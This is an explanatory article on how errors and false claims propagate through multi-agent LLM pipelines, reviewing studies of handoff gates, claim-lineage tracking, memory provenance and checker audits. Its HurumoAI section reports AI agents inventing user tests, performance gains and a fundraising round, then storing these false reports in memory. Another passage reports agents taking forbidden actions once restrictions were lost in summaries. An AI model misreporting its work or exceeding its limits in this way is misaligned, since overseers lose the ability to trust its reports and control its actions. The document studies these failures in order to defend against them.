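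An 8.3% rise to $71.2 billion implies a cost of about $65.7 billion the year before. If that earlier figure was right, Boeing's cost fell by about 4%, and the writer explained an increase that never happened. Correcting only the $71.2 billion in the final report would leave the 8.3% and the explanation in place.

To measure how often errors get through, Singh and Pawar used 140 questions from FinanceBench, a set of questions about company filings with known answers. As soon as the researcher agent finished, a program changed two or three numbers in its notes, adding 346 errors in total. It shifted dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15% to 40%, and percentages by 3 to 12 percentage points. The agents ran on GPT-4o mini.

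Two checkers then looked for the errors in every agent's output. One, GPT-4o acting as a judge, had to flag claims that seemed suspicious without seeing any sources. The other, a program, compared numbers with the known answers, the evidence from the filings and the researcher's original notes.

| Output checked | Found by the judge | Found by the number-matching program | Found by at least one |
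|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

The number of errors each checker caught fell most between the researcher and the analyst, where figures that a checker could look up became ratios that it had to work backwards from. The reviewer's editing made little difference. At the end of the chain, both checkers missed 82 errors (23.7%). Singh and Pawar write that every error was detectable at the first stage, so the chain must have hidden these 82. However, their detailed results show seven exceptions, which both checkers missed at the first stage and at least one caught later.

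Some of the 82 errors may also have been missing from the text rather than hidden in it. In a later experiment with a different model, Singh and Pawar found that, without any checks, 92.2% of the wrong numbers were still in the analyst's text and 65.9% were still in the writer's. The writer's share was presumably lower because a short report has no room for every figure. However, a report can omit a wrong number and still keep a conclusion based on it, for example by leaving out the $71.2 billion but keeping the sentence about rising costs.

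A stronger judge finds more errors, at least at the start of the chain. Given the researcher's altered notes, Llama 3 70B found 51.4% of the errors and Qwen3.5-397B found 87.0%. All the models Singh and Pawar compared on these notes were worse at finding errors in dollar amounts than in percentages, since $71.2 billion is about as believable a cost for Boeing as $63.1 billion. Singh and Pawar project that the Qwen model would find only 60% to 65% of the errors at the end of the chain, but they didn't measure this. Today's leading models would probably do better than any of these. Even so, a judge can't tell which of two believable costs Boeing reported unless it has memorized the figure or can open the filing.

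### Checking at every handoff

For their main experiment, Singh and Pawar rebuilt the chain with Gemini 2.5 Flash and ran three versions: one with no checks, one with the number-matching program run once after the last agent, and one with the same program run as a gate at each of the three handoffs. Each gate marked wrong numbers and added an instruction for the next agent to use the corrected ones. The three gates together added about 0.9 seconds.

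| | No checks | Check at the end | Gates at the handoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong numbers still in the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of the planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality score, from 1 to 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The gates clearly worked, but they differed from the end check in more than timing. They passed corrections to the next agent, while the end check could neither change the report nor send it back. Reports that went through the end check should therefore contain about as many errors as unchecked ones, and the gap of 2.3 percentage points is probably chance variation between runs. Singh and Pawar nevertheless describe timing as the only difference, and conclude that when a pipeline verifies matters more than whether it verifies.

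A fairer comparison would let the end check return the report to the writer with corrections, as Northfield's reviewer agent can. Because the end check would still have to find everything that later agents had built on the wrong number, the gates would probably keep some of their advantage, but this experiment can't show how much.

The same caution applies to the quality scores. According to Singh and Pawar, the gates lowered the score by 0.51 points compared with the end check. But the end check couldn't improve a report, so its reports should have scored the same as the unchecked ones, and they scored 0.28 points higher. The gated reports scored only 0.23 points below the unchecked ones, which is less than that difference. The score also measured only internal consistency, so a fluent report lost no points for a wrong number.

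### What each gate contributed

The next table gives the share of the 346 errors that each gate flagged.

| Gate | Errors flagged |
|---|---|
| Between researcher and analyst | 75.4% |
| Between analyst and writer | 51.7% |
| Between writer and reviewer | 10.7% |
| At least one gate | 76.9% |

Singh and Pawar model the chain as a Markov process, meaning that an error's chance of escaping detection at a gate depends on its current form (raw fact, derived figure or prose) but not on how it reached that form. They multiply the three escape rates, 0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893, and predict that 10.6% of errors escape detection at every gate.

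This calculation works only if each rate refers to the errors that the earlier gates missed, and the last row of the table shows that this isn't the case. If the second gate had caught 51.7% of the errors the first gate missed, those two gates would have caught 88% of all errors, but all three together caught only 76.9%. The remaining 23.1% got through, more than twice the predicted share. The first gate missed about 85 errors, and the other two caught only about five of them.

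All three gates used the same matching rule, so they missed mostly the same errors. For example, if the rule couldn't recognise 71,200 (in millions) as $71.2 billion, an error in that figure could pass every gate. Correlated misses also limit panels of judges.

With the gates in place, only 24.6% of the wrong numbers were still in the writer's text. The third gate flagged 10.7% of the original errors, which could be more than 40% of those it could have found. So its low yield also doesn't prove Singh and Pawar's inference that errors in prose are nearly impossible to catch.

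The first gate found nearly all the errors that the three gates found together, but this doesn't show that one gate is enough, because finding an error didn't always remove it. After the first gate, 70.2% of the wrong numbers were still in the analyst's output, compared with 92.2% without gates. The larger improvement came one step later, in the writer's text, which still contained 24.6% of the wrong numbers, compared with 65.9% without gates. The second gate may have helped by repeating the corrections, or the analyst may have quoted the wrong numbers next to the right ones and the writer then dropped them. Running the chain with only the first gate would help to show which explanation is right.

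In 87 of the 266 cases that the gates caught, the wrong value disappeared from the report but the right one didn't replace it. Singh and Pawar recommend putting the right value directly into the next agent's input instead of relying on the agent to follow an annotation.

### Gates without an answer key

In 266 interventions, Singh and Pawar's gates rejected a correct value only once. They could be this precise because the experiment supplied reference values. A deployed pipeline may have the filing but no reference values, so its gate first has to find the correct line in the filing and can pick the wrong one.

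In *Maat*, Elina (2026) tested gates that apply written rules. In one example, a contract allows a 10% discount and a pricing agent applies 40%. The arithmetic on the invoice is right, but the gate blocks the invoice because the discount breaks the contract. Elina, who works for the company that built the system, ran 522 trials of six workflows with 6 to 15 agents each. The gates stopped 94 of them, and 35 of those stops (37%) were false alarms caused by faults in the gates.

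In runs that either finished or stopped because of a real defect, the gates improved the average score by 8% to 29% in five workflows and made almost no difference in the sixth. But when Elina counted false alarms as failed work, runs with gates scored worse than runs without them in four workflows. The paper's first version reported gains in all six because three of its scoring programs counted every early stop as a caught defect. Developers who judge a gate by how many runs it stops will make the same mistake. Elina has since fixed the faults but has tested the fixes only on saved outputs.

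Another approach is to write new checks for each task. *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) describes VERIMAP, a system in which a planner model divides a task into subtasks and names every input and output. The planner also writes checks for each subtask, as Python code where possible and otherwise as instructions for a judge. An agent whose output fails gets up to three attempts. If none passes, the planner makes a new plan.

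One problem asked for a value of *x* at which an equation has no solution for any value of *a*. An agent proposed 2 and −2. Only 2 is right, because the equation holds for every *a* when *x* is −2. A judge with general instructions, which saw only the latest step, accepted both values. VERIMAP's planner had passed the original equation to this step and written a Python check for the step, which caught the error.

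The table compares VERIMAP with a single agent and with the same kind of pipeline using a general judge. Both pipelines used GPT-4.1 for planning and the cheaper GPT-4o mini for the rest, while the single agent used only GPT-4.1.

| Tasks | General judge | VERIMAP | Single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult programming tasks | 28.4% | 40.5% | 36.5% |
| Olympiad mathematics | 29.0% | 41.2% | 40.8% |

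The checks written for each subtask helped much more than the general judge, but passing them was weak evidence that an answer was right. On the olympiad problems, 58.8% of VERIMAP's answers were wrong, and Xu and colleagues report a false-accept rate of 55.4%. These figures are consistent only if that rate is a share of all answers, which means that about 94% of the wrong answers passed the checks. Retries partly explain this, because when a system keeps trying until its checks pass, the errors that remain are mostly ones the checks can't detect.

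Stricter checks also caused more false alarms. On the programming tasks, VERIMAP cut false accepts from 71.6% to 23.0% of all answers but raised false alarms from zero to 21.6%.

### A chain in which hallucination fell

Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) got a more encouraging result in *Hallucination Cascade*. They ran 250 chains of two models and 250 chains of three on ten topics, from photosynthesis to the Roman Empire. They scored each answer for hallucination on a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better. In the chains of three, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first model to 0.272 for the last. Factual accuracy, which they measured separately, fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769.

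They also followed individual claims from one answer to the next. The next model corrected a false claim in 35.2% of cases, weakened one in 19.4%, kept one in 21.3%, and made one worse in 7.3%. These results don't necessarily contradict Singh and Pawar's, because the two chains worked very differently.

| | Singh and Pawar | Jamshidi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What a later agent receives | Only the previous agent's text | The original question and all earlier answers |
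| Where the errors come from | A program plants them | The models make them |
| Subject | Figures from company filings | General knowledge |
| What the study measures | Whether a particular error is detected or remains | The average score of an answer's claims |

A model that reads an earlier answer about photosynthesis can often correct it from memory, because the right facts appear throughout its training text. It also has the original question, so it can start again if that answer is wrong. Boeing's cost in a particular year is much harder to recall, and Singh and Pawar's later agents saw neither the filing nor the question. Planting an error lets researchers test whether later agents pass on that particular mistake, while an average over natural errors also includes new mistakes that later agents make. Jamshidi and colleagues list runs with planted errors among their experiments but don't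 report their results separately.

The scoring method explains how hallucination and accuracy could fall together. An answer's score is the average of its claims' scores, which depend partly on how closely each claim resembles an entry in a list of reference facts. In a simplified example, eight claims score 0.1 each and two true claims that aren't on the list score 1 each, so the average is 0.28. If the next model deletes the two unlisted claims, the average falls to 0.1, although the answer has only lost true information. Deletions made up 11.4% of the changes that Jamshidi and colleagues tracked.

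The order of the models also matters. The published averages show that GPT-5.3 always came first in the main runs and Llama 3 70B always came last in the chains of three, so the lower final score could reflect a difference between the models. In further runs with other orders, chains that ended with GPT-5.3 finished at 0.326 and 0.338, compared with 0.263 and 0.271 for those that ended with Llama. But GPT-5.3 averaged 0.418 when it came first, and its accuracy was about 0.79 in both positions. Working from earlier answers therefore seems to have helped lower the score, although part of the fall in the main runs probably came from ending with Llama.

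Access to sources improved accuracy more than extra models did. A single model with retrieved documents had an accuracy of 0.798 in one comparison and 0.815 in another, compared with 0.769 for the chain. However, the single model had a worse hallucination score.

### What to pass on at a handoff

In many pipelines, each agent summarises the previous agent's summary. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) measured the harm this causes, using chains of eight agents in small artificial worlds with hidden rules. Each agent played once and then wrote a note of at most 300 characters for the next. Agents usually succeeded when they received a 300-character note from the world's designer, so the limit left enough space for the information they needed.

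When a note contained a false statement about the rules, the next note repeated it 60% of the time and corrected it only 16% of the time with GPT-6.1 Sol. With GPT-6 Astra, the next note repeated it 49% of the time and corrected it 20% of the time. False statements were rare, however, and missing facts did more damage. If one note lacked a fact, the next note supplied it only about 15% of the time.

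Liu then let the writer of each note read the full record of all earlier attempts, but kept the 300-character limit on notes. In the ten worlds where the chain had lost the most, GPT-6.1 Sol's average score rose from 1.65 to 3.47 out of 5. A single agent that remembered everything scored 4.24. Across all 56 worlds the gain was smaller, from 3.77 to 4.16. Telling the writers to keep a list of confirmed and rejected rules didn't help, so access to the record mattered more than the format of the notes. Northfield's writer agent should likewise get both the researcher's original records and the analyst's account of them.

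The form of the handoff can matter too. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) tested how well one agent continues another's unfinished work. On 739 artificial tasks, GPT-5.4 met every requirement in 42.8% of cases when given a prose summary, and in 52.1% when given a structured record of similar length that listed facts, commitments, completed actions and remaining work. With the full history, it met every requirement in 57.9% of cases.

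A structured record doesn't always work better than an excerpt of recent messages, however. Kimi K2's average score was lower with the structured record. When Li and colleagues also required the reported order status to be correct, five of the six models met all requirements less often with the structured record than with the excerpt, but most of these differences could be due to chance.

Summaries can also lose restrictions. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026), restrictions on the next agent's actions survived in all 120 cases when the agent received them directly, but in only 65.8% of cases after one kind of summary. After that summary, the agent took a forbidden action in 30.8% of cases. A qualifier such as "unaudited" could get lost in the same way.

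In *CaveAgent* (Ran, Wan and colleagues, 2026), agents can work in a shared Python session, so an analyst agent can open the researcher's table instead of reading a text description of it. This removes one opportunity to miscopy a number, but it doesn't correct numbers that were already wrong in the table. Ran and colleagues measured improvements only for single agents that use tools, and they support sharing data between agents with case studies. Singh and Pawar didn't test structured handoffs, so nobody has compared structured handoffs with gates on the same errors.

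### Finding the step where an error began

When a false claim reaches the final report, the developer needs to know which step introduced it. *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can find that step, defined as the earliest one whose correction would have led to the right answer. The researchers collected 693 trajectories from seven agent systems, 443 of which ended in a wrong answer, and gave them to 13 models.

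With standard instructions, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found the responsible step in 41.1% of the faulty trajectories, compared with 8.7% for random guessing. Errors in tool use were the hardest to trace, and the five commercial models found 11.6% of them on average. GPT-5 found the step in 40.3% of trajectories with up to five steps, but in only 23.9% of those with eleven or more. When it checked one step at a time and stopped at the first error it detected, its overall result rose from 32.7% to 42.7%, but it used more than three times as many tokens.

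The researchers deliberately made the test difficult by removing every trajectory on which four judge models fully agreed. Even the human annotators initially agreed on the step only 77.9% of the time. The tested models also date from 2024 and 2025, but later work suggests the task is still hard. On other trajectories, the method in *FALAT* (2026) identified the responsible agent about 70% of the time. It found the exact step in 46.0% of algorithm-generated trajectories and 29.1% of hand-crafted ones.

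These percentages mean little unless they are compared with the score of a simple rule. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) points out that if the error is usually in the last step, a program that always answers "the last step" will score well without reading anything. A tracing method should have to beat the best such rule.

Good provenance removes much of this guesswork for figures. If every number in the Northfield report has the ID of its source record, a program can trace a wrong growth rate back to the analyst's formula, the revenue figure and the page of the filing. The developer then needs a model only for errors without such a trail, such as a bad plan or an unsupported explanation.

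### Gates for the Northfield pipeline

A Northfield pipeline along these lines would pass structured records together with the prose and check them at each stage.

| Stage | What the next agent receives | Check |
|---|---|---|
| After the researcher | Notes, plus each figure with its period, unit and page | Compare each figure with the cited page |
| After the analyst | The original records, plus each result with its formula and inputs | Match the inputs to the records and recompute |
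| After the writer | A draft with a record ID for each figure and a source for each explanation | Flag numbers without a record and explanations without support |
| Before publication | The draft, all the records and the filing | Compare the draft with the filing and return any errors |

The check after the researcher deserves the most effort, because the claims are still in the same form as in the filing, but it can't replace the later checks. Singh and Pawar planted every error at the first stage, so their results don't measure how well later checks catch new errors, such as the writer's unsupported sentence about European demand.

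When a check between steps shows that a figure is wrong, a program should replace it in the record and rerun every step that used it. Otherwise the growth rate calculated from it, and the explanation of that rate, will stay in the report after the figure is corrected. If the check is inconclusive, the pipeline should hold back that claim and continue unrelated work, so that a false alarm doesn't stop the whole report. The same check should run before any agent saves a claim to shared memory, where many other agents may read it.

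The last reviewer needs the filing as well as the records, because a misreading that passes the first check will be in every record, calculation and draft that depends on it.

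## How false claims spread through groups of agents and shared memory

In a chain, each agent works mostly from the previous agent's text. Many systems instead let an agent read messages from several others, or search a shared memory of text that agents wrote earlier. The same false claim can then reach an agent by several routes, and each copy can look like new evidence.

### Why repetition looks like confirmation

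Suppose Northfield's researcher agent invents the headcount of 1,200. Three other agents, which cover sales, staffing and competitors, read its notes and repeat the figure in their own reports. A coordinating agent that receives all three reports seems to have three sources for the headcount, although they all repeat the same invented figure.

Counting copied reports as independent can greatly understate the chance of error, even when the first agent is usually right. Suppose one agent's report multiplies the odds that a figure is correct by 4. Starting from even odds, three independent reports would raise them to 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, but three copies of the same notes raise them only to 4 to 1. A coordinator that treats the copies as independent would estimate the chance of error as 1 in 65 when it is 1 in 5.

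A single agent can spread a false claim through shared memory. If the agent saves a guess and retrieves it a week later, the guess looks the same as a checked fact. Each new document that repeats the guess is also one more result that later searches can return.

### A model of adoption and recovery

*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes this spread with a model much like those for infectious diseases, following one false claim through a group of agents. An agent has adopted the claim if its output states it or reaches a conclusion that depends on it. Mentioning the claim only to reject it doesn't count.

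| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *s*ᵢ(*t*) | The probability that agent *i* has adopted the claim at round *t* |
| *a*ᵢⱼ | 1 if agent *i* reads agent *j*'s output, otherwise 0 |
| *A* | The matrix of all the *a*ᵢⱼ, which describes who reads whom |
| β | The probability that an agent with the claim passes it to a given reader in one round |
| δ | The recovery rate, which is the share of adoption that correction, outside checks or forgetting removes each round |

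The update equation gives each agent's probability in the next round:

> *s*ᵢ(*t*+1) = (1 − δ) × *s*ᵢ(*t*) + (1 − *s*ᵢ(*t*)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β × *a*ᵢⱼ × *s*ⱼ(*t*))]

The first term covers an agent that already had the claim and didn't recover. The second covers an agent that didn't have it and picked it up from at least one of the agents it reads. ∏ⱼ multiplies the chances that each of those agents fails to pass it on. With β = 0.4, an agent that hears the claim from one adopter has a 40% chance of adopting it, from two adopters 64%, and from three 78%. The model treats every message as a separate chance of adoption, even if all the messages originate from one invention.

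Suppose three agents all read each other, and agent 1 starts with a false claim. Let β be 0.4 and δ be 0.1. After one round, agent 1's probability is 0.9 and the others' is 0.4. Agent 2's probability after the second round is then:

> 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.6 × [1 − (1 − 0.4 × 0.9) × (1 − 0.4 × 0.4)] = 0.36 + 0.28 = 0.64

The last column of the table shows the same group with better checks, which lower β to 0.1 and raise δ to 0.5.

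| Round | Agent 1 | Agents 2 and 3 | Average | Average with better checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 90% | 40% | 57% | 23% |
| 2 | 84% | 64% | 70% | 16% |
| 3 | 83% | 76% | 78% | 10% |

Without the better checks, the average settles at about 85%. Xie and colleagues say a false consensus has formed when the average stays above a chosen threshold for a set number of rounds.

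### Testing the amplification condition

The equation also yields a shortcut for predicting whether a claim will spread. While few agents have the claim, the chance of hearing it from two of them at once is negligible, so the product reduces to a simple sum. Each round then multiplies adoption by roughly 1 − δ + βρ(*A*). This factor is above 1, meaning that the claim spreads, when:

> βρ(*A*) > δ

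Here ρ(*A*) is the spectral radius of *A*, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. It measures how fast messages multiply if every agent keeps forwarding whatever it receives. In a group of *n* agents that all read each other, it is *n* − 1. For the three agents above, βρ(*A*) is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, above the recovery rate of 0.1. With the better checks, βρ(*A*) is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, below the recovery rate of 0.5, so the claim dies out.

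In a strictly one-way chain, no message ever returns to an earlier agent, so ρ(*A*) is zero and the condition can't hold, however readily the agents copy each other. But when Xie and colleagues tested a one-way chain of five agents, which they call "layered", average adoption reached 92% within five rounds. With their fitted values of β = 0.92 and δ = 0.005, the condition would require 0 to be greater than 0.005.

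The paper doesn't discuss this conflict, although it describes the condition as a heuristic and not a calibrated predictor of risk. With the same β and δ, the update equation does show the claim spreading through a three-agent chain, with average adoption rising from 33% to 64% after one round and 94% after two. The condition fails for a chain because it describes long-run growth. The first agent gradually recovers and no other agent can pass the claim back to it, so the claim must eventually fade. At a recovery rate of 0.5% per round, however, the first agent's adoption probability takes about 140 rounds to halve, and a real pipeline would have published its report long before then. For a chain, a developer should look at β and the number of handoffs instead.

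The 92% is also little evidence about false beliefs, because "adoption" in this experiment meant repeating a meaningless random codeword, which the agents had no reason to reject. The fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because the calculation started every agent at the same average probability, when only one agent had started with the codeword.

A test with a meaningful claim produced similar numbers. Xie and colleagues put a plausible but outdated notice about a data source into one agent's instructions, in systems built with six popular software frameworks. Some of these systems had a reviewer agent. In five of the six, every agent adopted the notice in every run, and in the sixth, adoption averaged 89%. Putting the notice in the instructions makes the test severe, because developers build agents to follow their instructions. When a false claim arrived as a plain message instead, it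 rarely reached the final output in most settings, but in one setting it did so 47% of the time. Disguised claims usually reached the final output. A single value of β for a whole system does not show these differences.

How far a false claim spread also depended on where it started. In two systems with a central coordinator, a false claim that started with the coordinator reached every agent. When it started with a worker, adoption was only 10% in one system and 16% in the other. A developer who can thoroughly check only one agent's messages should probably check the coordinator's.

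### Tracking each claim's origin

To contain false claims, Xie and colleagues built a program that intercepts every message between agents. It maintains a lineage graph, which records each claim with its source, the time, and the other claims that support or contradict it. The program handles a message in four steps:

1. It splits the message into single claims.
2. It compares each claim with those it has already confirmed. It passes claims that follow from them and blocks claims that contradict them.
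3. It treats the remaining claims as uncertain. On its fastest setting, it forwards them with a warning label. The balanced setting also checks uncertain claims from influential agents, such as a coordinator, and the strict setting checks them all.
4. If it has blocked a claim, it returns the message to the sender with the conflicting evidence and asks for a rewrite. After a limited number of failed attempts, it removes the claim.

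The table compares the three settings with a simpler defence in which each agent reviews its own message before sending it. The results are averages over three frameworks and three kinds of planted claim.

| Defence | Final outputs without the false claim | Without it and also usable | Tokens per usable output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review | 32% | 32% | 12,749 |
| Lineage graph, fast | 89% | 88% | 21,227 |
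| Lineage graph, balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 |
| Lineage graph, strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 |

Xie and colleagues summarise this as preventing "final infection" in at least 89% of runs. That is true of the averages, but in the worst combination of framework and planted claim, the fast setting kept only 58% of outputs clean. The figures also cover only the final output, which can be clean even if some agents adopted the claim earlier.

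Separate measurements also suggested that the defence reduced adoption. In one system, adoption fell from 80% without the defence to 18% on the fast setting and 4% on the strict one. The amplification condition held in all three cases, so it would have predicted growth even where the defence worked. Together with the one-way chain, this is a good reason not to use the condition as a safety test.

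Handling claims individually preserved useful information. A method that judged whole messages instead kept 79% of outputs free of the false claim, but only 11% of outputs were both free of it and usable, because the method replaced every suspicious message with a placeholder. When the program could screen and check claims but not block them, only 3% of outputs were free of the false claim, about the same as with no defence.

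The program checked uncertain claims against a knowledge base that the researchers had built for the purpose. An operator without one would have to find the evidence elsewhere, and would probably get worse results. If the program mistakenly adds a false claim to its list of confirmed claims, it will accept every later restatement of that claim and reject the correction as a contradiction. The program should therefore be able to change a confirmed claim back to "uncertain" when new evidence appears.

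### Do independent agents make 17 times as many errors?

Central coordination gives one agent a lot of influence, but it also creates a natural place for a check. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of group across 260 configurations, each a combination of a model, an arrangement of agents and a set of tasks. The tasks came from six benchmarks, including web research, financial analysis and software repair. Every arrangement had the same tools and prompts and a matched computing budget.

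The reported "error amplification" is 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for agents with a central coordinator. The success rates rule out the possibility that 17.2 means 17 times as many wrong answers. The ratios in the table are each arrangement's failure rate divided by the single agent's, calculated from the published averages.

| Arrangement | Tasks solved | Ratio of failure rates | Reported amplification |
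|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1 | 1.0 |
| Independent: agents work alone and the system joins their answers without comparing them | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Centralised: a coordinator assigns work and cross-checks it | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Decentralised: agents debate until they agree | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Hybrid: a coordinator, plus direct messages between agents | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

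The single agent failed 53.4% of its tasks, so even a group that failed every task would fail only about 1.9 times as often (1/0.534). Kim and colleagues put the task-level ratio at roughly 1.1 to 1.3, slightly higher than these averages imply.

The larger figure is what Kim and colleagues call a trace-level measure. They define it as the extra computation caused by coordination failures, and estimate it from the tokens in the agents' execution records. They give no formula, and the definition is hard to apply to independent agents, which never communicate and for which the paper records no coordination failures. The paper also gives each arrangement one fixed value for all six benchmarks. When Kim and colleagues used these values to help predict performance, the amplification figure had no statistically significant effect of its own.

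Independent agents had a factual error rate 4.6% higher than a single agent's, while groups whose agents checked each other's work made 22.7% fewer errors on average. These figures suggest that comparing agents' answers catches some mistakes that remain when the answers are simply combined.

How much a group helps depends far more on the task. On the financial tasks, which most resemble the Northfield report, a single agent succeeded 34.9% of the time and a centralised group 63.1%. Even independent agents did 57% better than the single agent there, despite the 17.2 figure. On a planning game in which each step depended on the last, every kind of group did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent.

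### Where groups of agents go wrong

To classify errors, Kim and colleagues built on the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which Mert Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. According to Xie and colleagues, MAST draws on more than 1,600 records of multi-agent runs and sorts 14 kinds of failure into three groups. The examples in the table apply them to Northfield.

| Group | Example |
|---|---|
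| System design | The instructions don't tell the analyst agent which year's accounts to use |
| Misalignment between agents | The writer agent ignores the analyst's correction |
| Task verification | The reviewer agent approves the report without opening the filing |

Unclear instructions and poor delegation are recurring causes of failure, so better checking can't fix every case. If nobody specified the year, a reviewer may be unable to tell that the analyst used the wrong one.

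Of the error types Kim and colleagues categorised, a coordinator most reduced failures to use information that the group had already established, from 24.1% with independent agents to 8.3%. Contradictions fell from 16.8% to 9.1%, but accumulated numerical errors fell only from 23.2% to 18.3%. A slightly wrong number is harder to spot by reading. Hybrid groups had a higher rate of coordination failures than centralised groups, at 12.4% compared with 1.8%.

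### HurumoAI

In the summer of 2025 the journalist Evan Ratliff started HurumoAI, a company whose other co-founders and employees were AI agents. Each agent could make phone calls, send emails and post in the company's chat. Each also had its own memory. The memory of Kyle, the agent that served as chief executive, was a Google document that recorded every event since its creation.

As Ratliff explains in Clearer Thinking's *What happens when your co-workers are AIs?* (2026), Kyle's original instructions said little more than that it was a start-up founder. When Ratliff asked about its background, Kyle said it had attended Stanford and worked at two earlier start-ups. The scaffolding saved this answer to Kyle's memory document. The next time someone asked, Kyle gave the same account, and that conversation added another copy to the document, which eventually grew to around 300 pages.

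A model playing a founder could be expected to invent an education, and this does little harm when everyone knows the executive is a program, but the agents invented business facts in the same way. One phoned Ratliff to report tests with 200 users that had never happened. According to Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents*, the technical chief reported a 40% improvement in the app's performance on phones when no development work had taken place. Kyle claimed that the company had raised a seven-figure investment, but Ratliff says in Scientific American's *What happens when you let AI agents run an entire start-up* that it had raised nothing.

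Agents often falsely report that they have finished work, but in this case their memory made the false reports last. Rock-Torcivia writes that once an agent had made something up, it would later recall it as true. Newser's *Startup founder goes all in on AI workers chaos ensues*, a summary of an article by Ratliff, also reports that invented project milestones and imaginary backgrounds entered the agents' memories. Outsiders could add false memories too. If a stranger claimed to have been on a trip with the agent Kyle, Kyle would agree and add details of its own.

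The agents also did real work. They wrote all the code for Sloth Surf, an app that browses the web for people tempted to procrastinate and then emails them a summary. They had a working prototype within three months, and Ratliff told Clearer Thinking that thousands of people use the app. Kyle could also find investors interested in AI, compile their details and send them tailored emails in about 15 minutes, although some of the addresses were wrong.

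Ratliff guessed that the agents invented about 10% of what they reported. All four accounts rely on Ratliff, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. Even if the true share was lower, Ratliff had to check every report to find the false ones, which took up much of the time the agents were supposed to save.

### Storing evidence with each memory

A memory that stores only sentences can't distinguish a test that happened from one that an agent made up. The scaffolding should therefore save each claim with its evidence and its status. Two entries in Northfield's shared memory might look like this:

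| Field | Revenue | Headcount |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Northfield reported revenue of $460 million | Northfield employs about 1,200 people |
| Period it covers | 2025 | Unknown |
| Saved on | 3 March 2026 | 5 March 2026 |
| Origin | Researcher agent | Writer agent |
| Evidence | Annual filing, page 62, and the tool call that opened it | None |
| Status | Confirmed | Not established |

Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, applies an idea from database research to agents' memories by recording both when a fact holds and when the system stored it. Suppose Northfield corrects its 2025 revenue to $430 million in June 2026. The memory should add a new entry that marks the old one as superseded. An agent that looks up the 2025 revenue then gets the corrected figure, and the operator can still find every report that relied on the old one between March and June.

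Retrieving a memory must never raise its verification status. If an agent reads a headcount from memory and repeats it in a new report, the memory system should link the new statement to the original entry, so that all statements with the same origin count as one piece of evidence.

An agent shouldn't decide whether its own claim counts as confirmed. Otherwise, Kyle could have confirmed the investment it claimed. A program could check the company's bank records for the deposit and look for the testers' sessions to check the claim about user tests. If an agent needs an invented personality, the developer should write it and keep it separate from the company's records.

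A claim's status should also affect how the system uses the claim. A memory search should return the status along with the text, and the software that assembles a report should either leave out any claim marked "not established" or state that it is unconfirmed. Xie and colleagues' program had almost no effect when it checked claims without blocking the false ones, and a warning label that agents can ignore may do little better.

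Developers who add these fields to an existing memory will find many entries with no recorded evidence. They should mark all of them "not established" at first, including the ones that are probably true, and check each entry before an agent uses it again.

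## Measuring a checker and deciding what to accept

A memory entry marked "confirmed" is only as reliable as the checker that confirmed it. Developers can measure the checker's reliability by testing it on claims they already know to be true or false, and by having someone independently review a sample of what it accepts. The checker will still accept some false claims, so developers then have to decide which claims to publish.

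### Planting known errors

To audit a checker, the developer takes claims that people have confirmed, makes some of them false, and mixes them with the unaltered ones. In the Northfield report, the developer could change $460 million to $490 million, or "expects to open a second plant" to "will open". The checker's false-accept rate is the share of altered claims it accepts, and its false-alarm rate is the share of unaltered claims it rejects.

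In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all deletions, so an audit should cover missing information as well as wrong information. Litvak didn't count false alarms.

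The checker for AI research papers in *To Err Is Human* (2025) caught 60.0% of 90 planted errors, and people who examined its 316 flags on published papers confirmed 263 (83.2%). Judging flags takes human effort because a program that compares them only with the planted errors will count a genuine error that was already in the paper as a false alarm. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) acknowledges this problem in its own scoring.

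The audit has to include true claims because some checkers reject everything. *VerifierBench* (2026) tested programs that models had written to check agents' work. In one batch of 222 programs, about a third rejected everything, and they produced more than 93% of the false alarms.

### How many accepted claims are false

How far a reader can trust an accepted claim depends on both the checker's two error rates and the base rate, which is the share of claims that were false before the check. Suppose a checker catches 80% of false claims and wrongly rejects 5% of true ones. The table shows the results for 1,000 claims from a fairly good writer agent and 1,000 from a poor one.

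| | 100 claims are false | 500 claims are false |
|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 855 | 475 |
| False claims accepted | 20 | 100 |
| False claims rejected | 80 | 400 |
| True claims rejected | 45 | 25 |
| Share of accepted claims that are false | 20/875 = 2.3% | 100/575 = 17.4% |
| Share of rejected claims that are true | 45/125 = 36% | 25/425 = 5.9% |

The checker is the same in both columns, but an accepted claim from the poor writer is more than seven times as likely to be false. If a writer made only 10 false claims in 1,000, about 50 of the checker's 58 rejections would be false alarms. Someone who looked only at the rejections might then switch off the checker, even though it was working as well as before.

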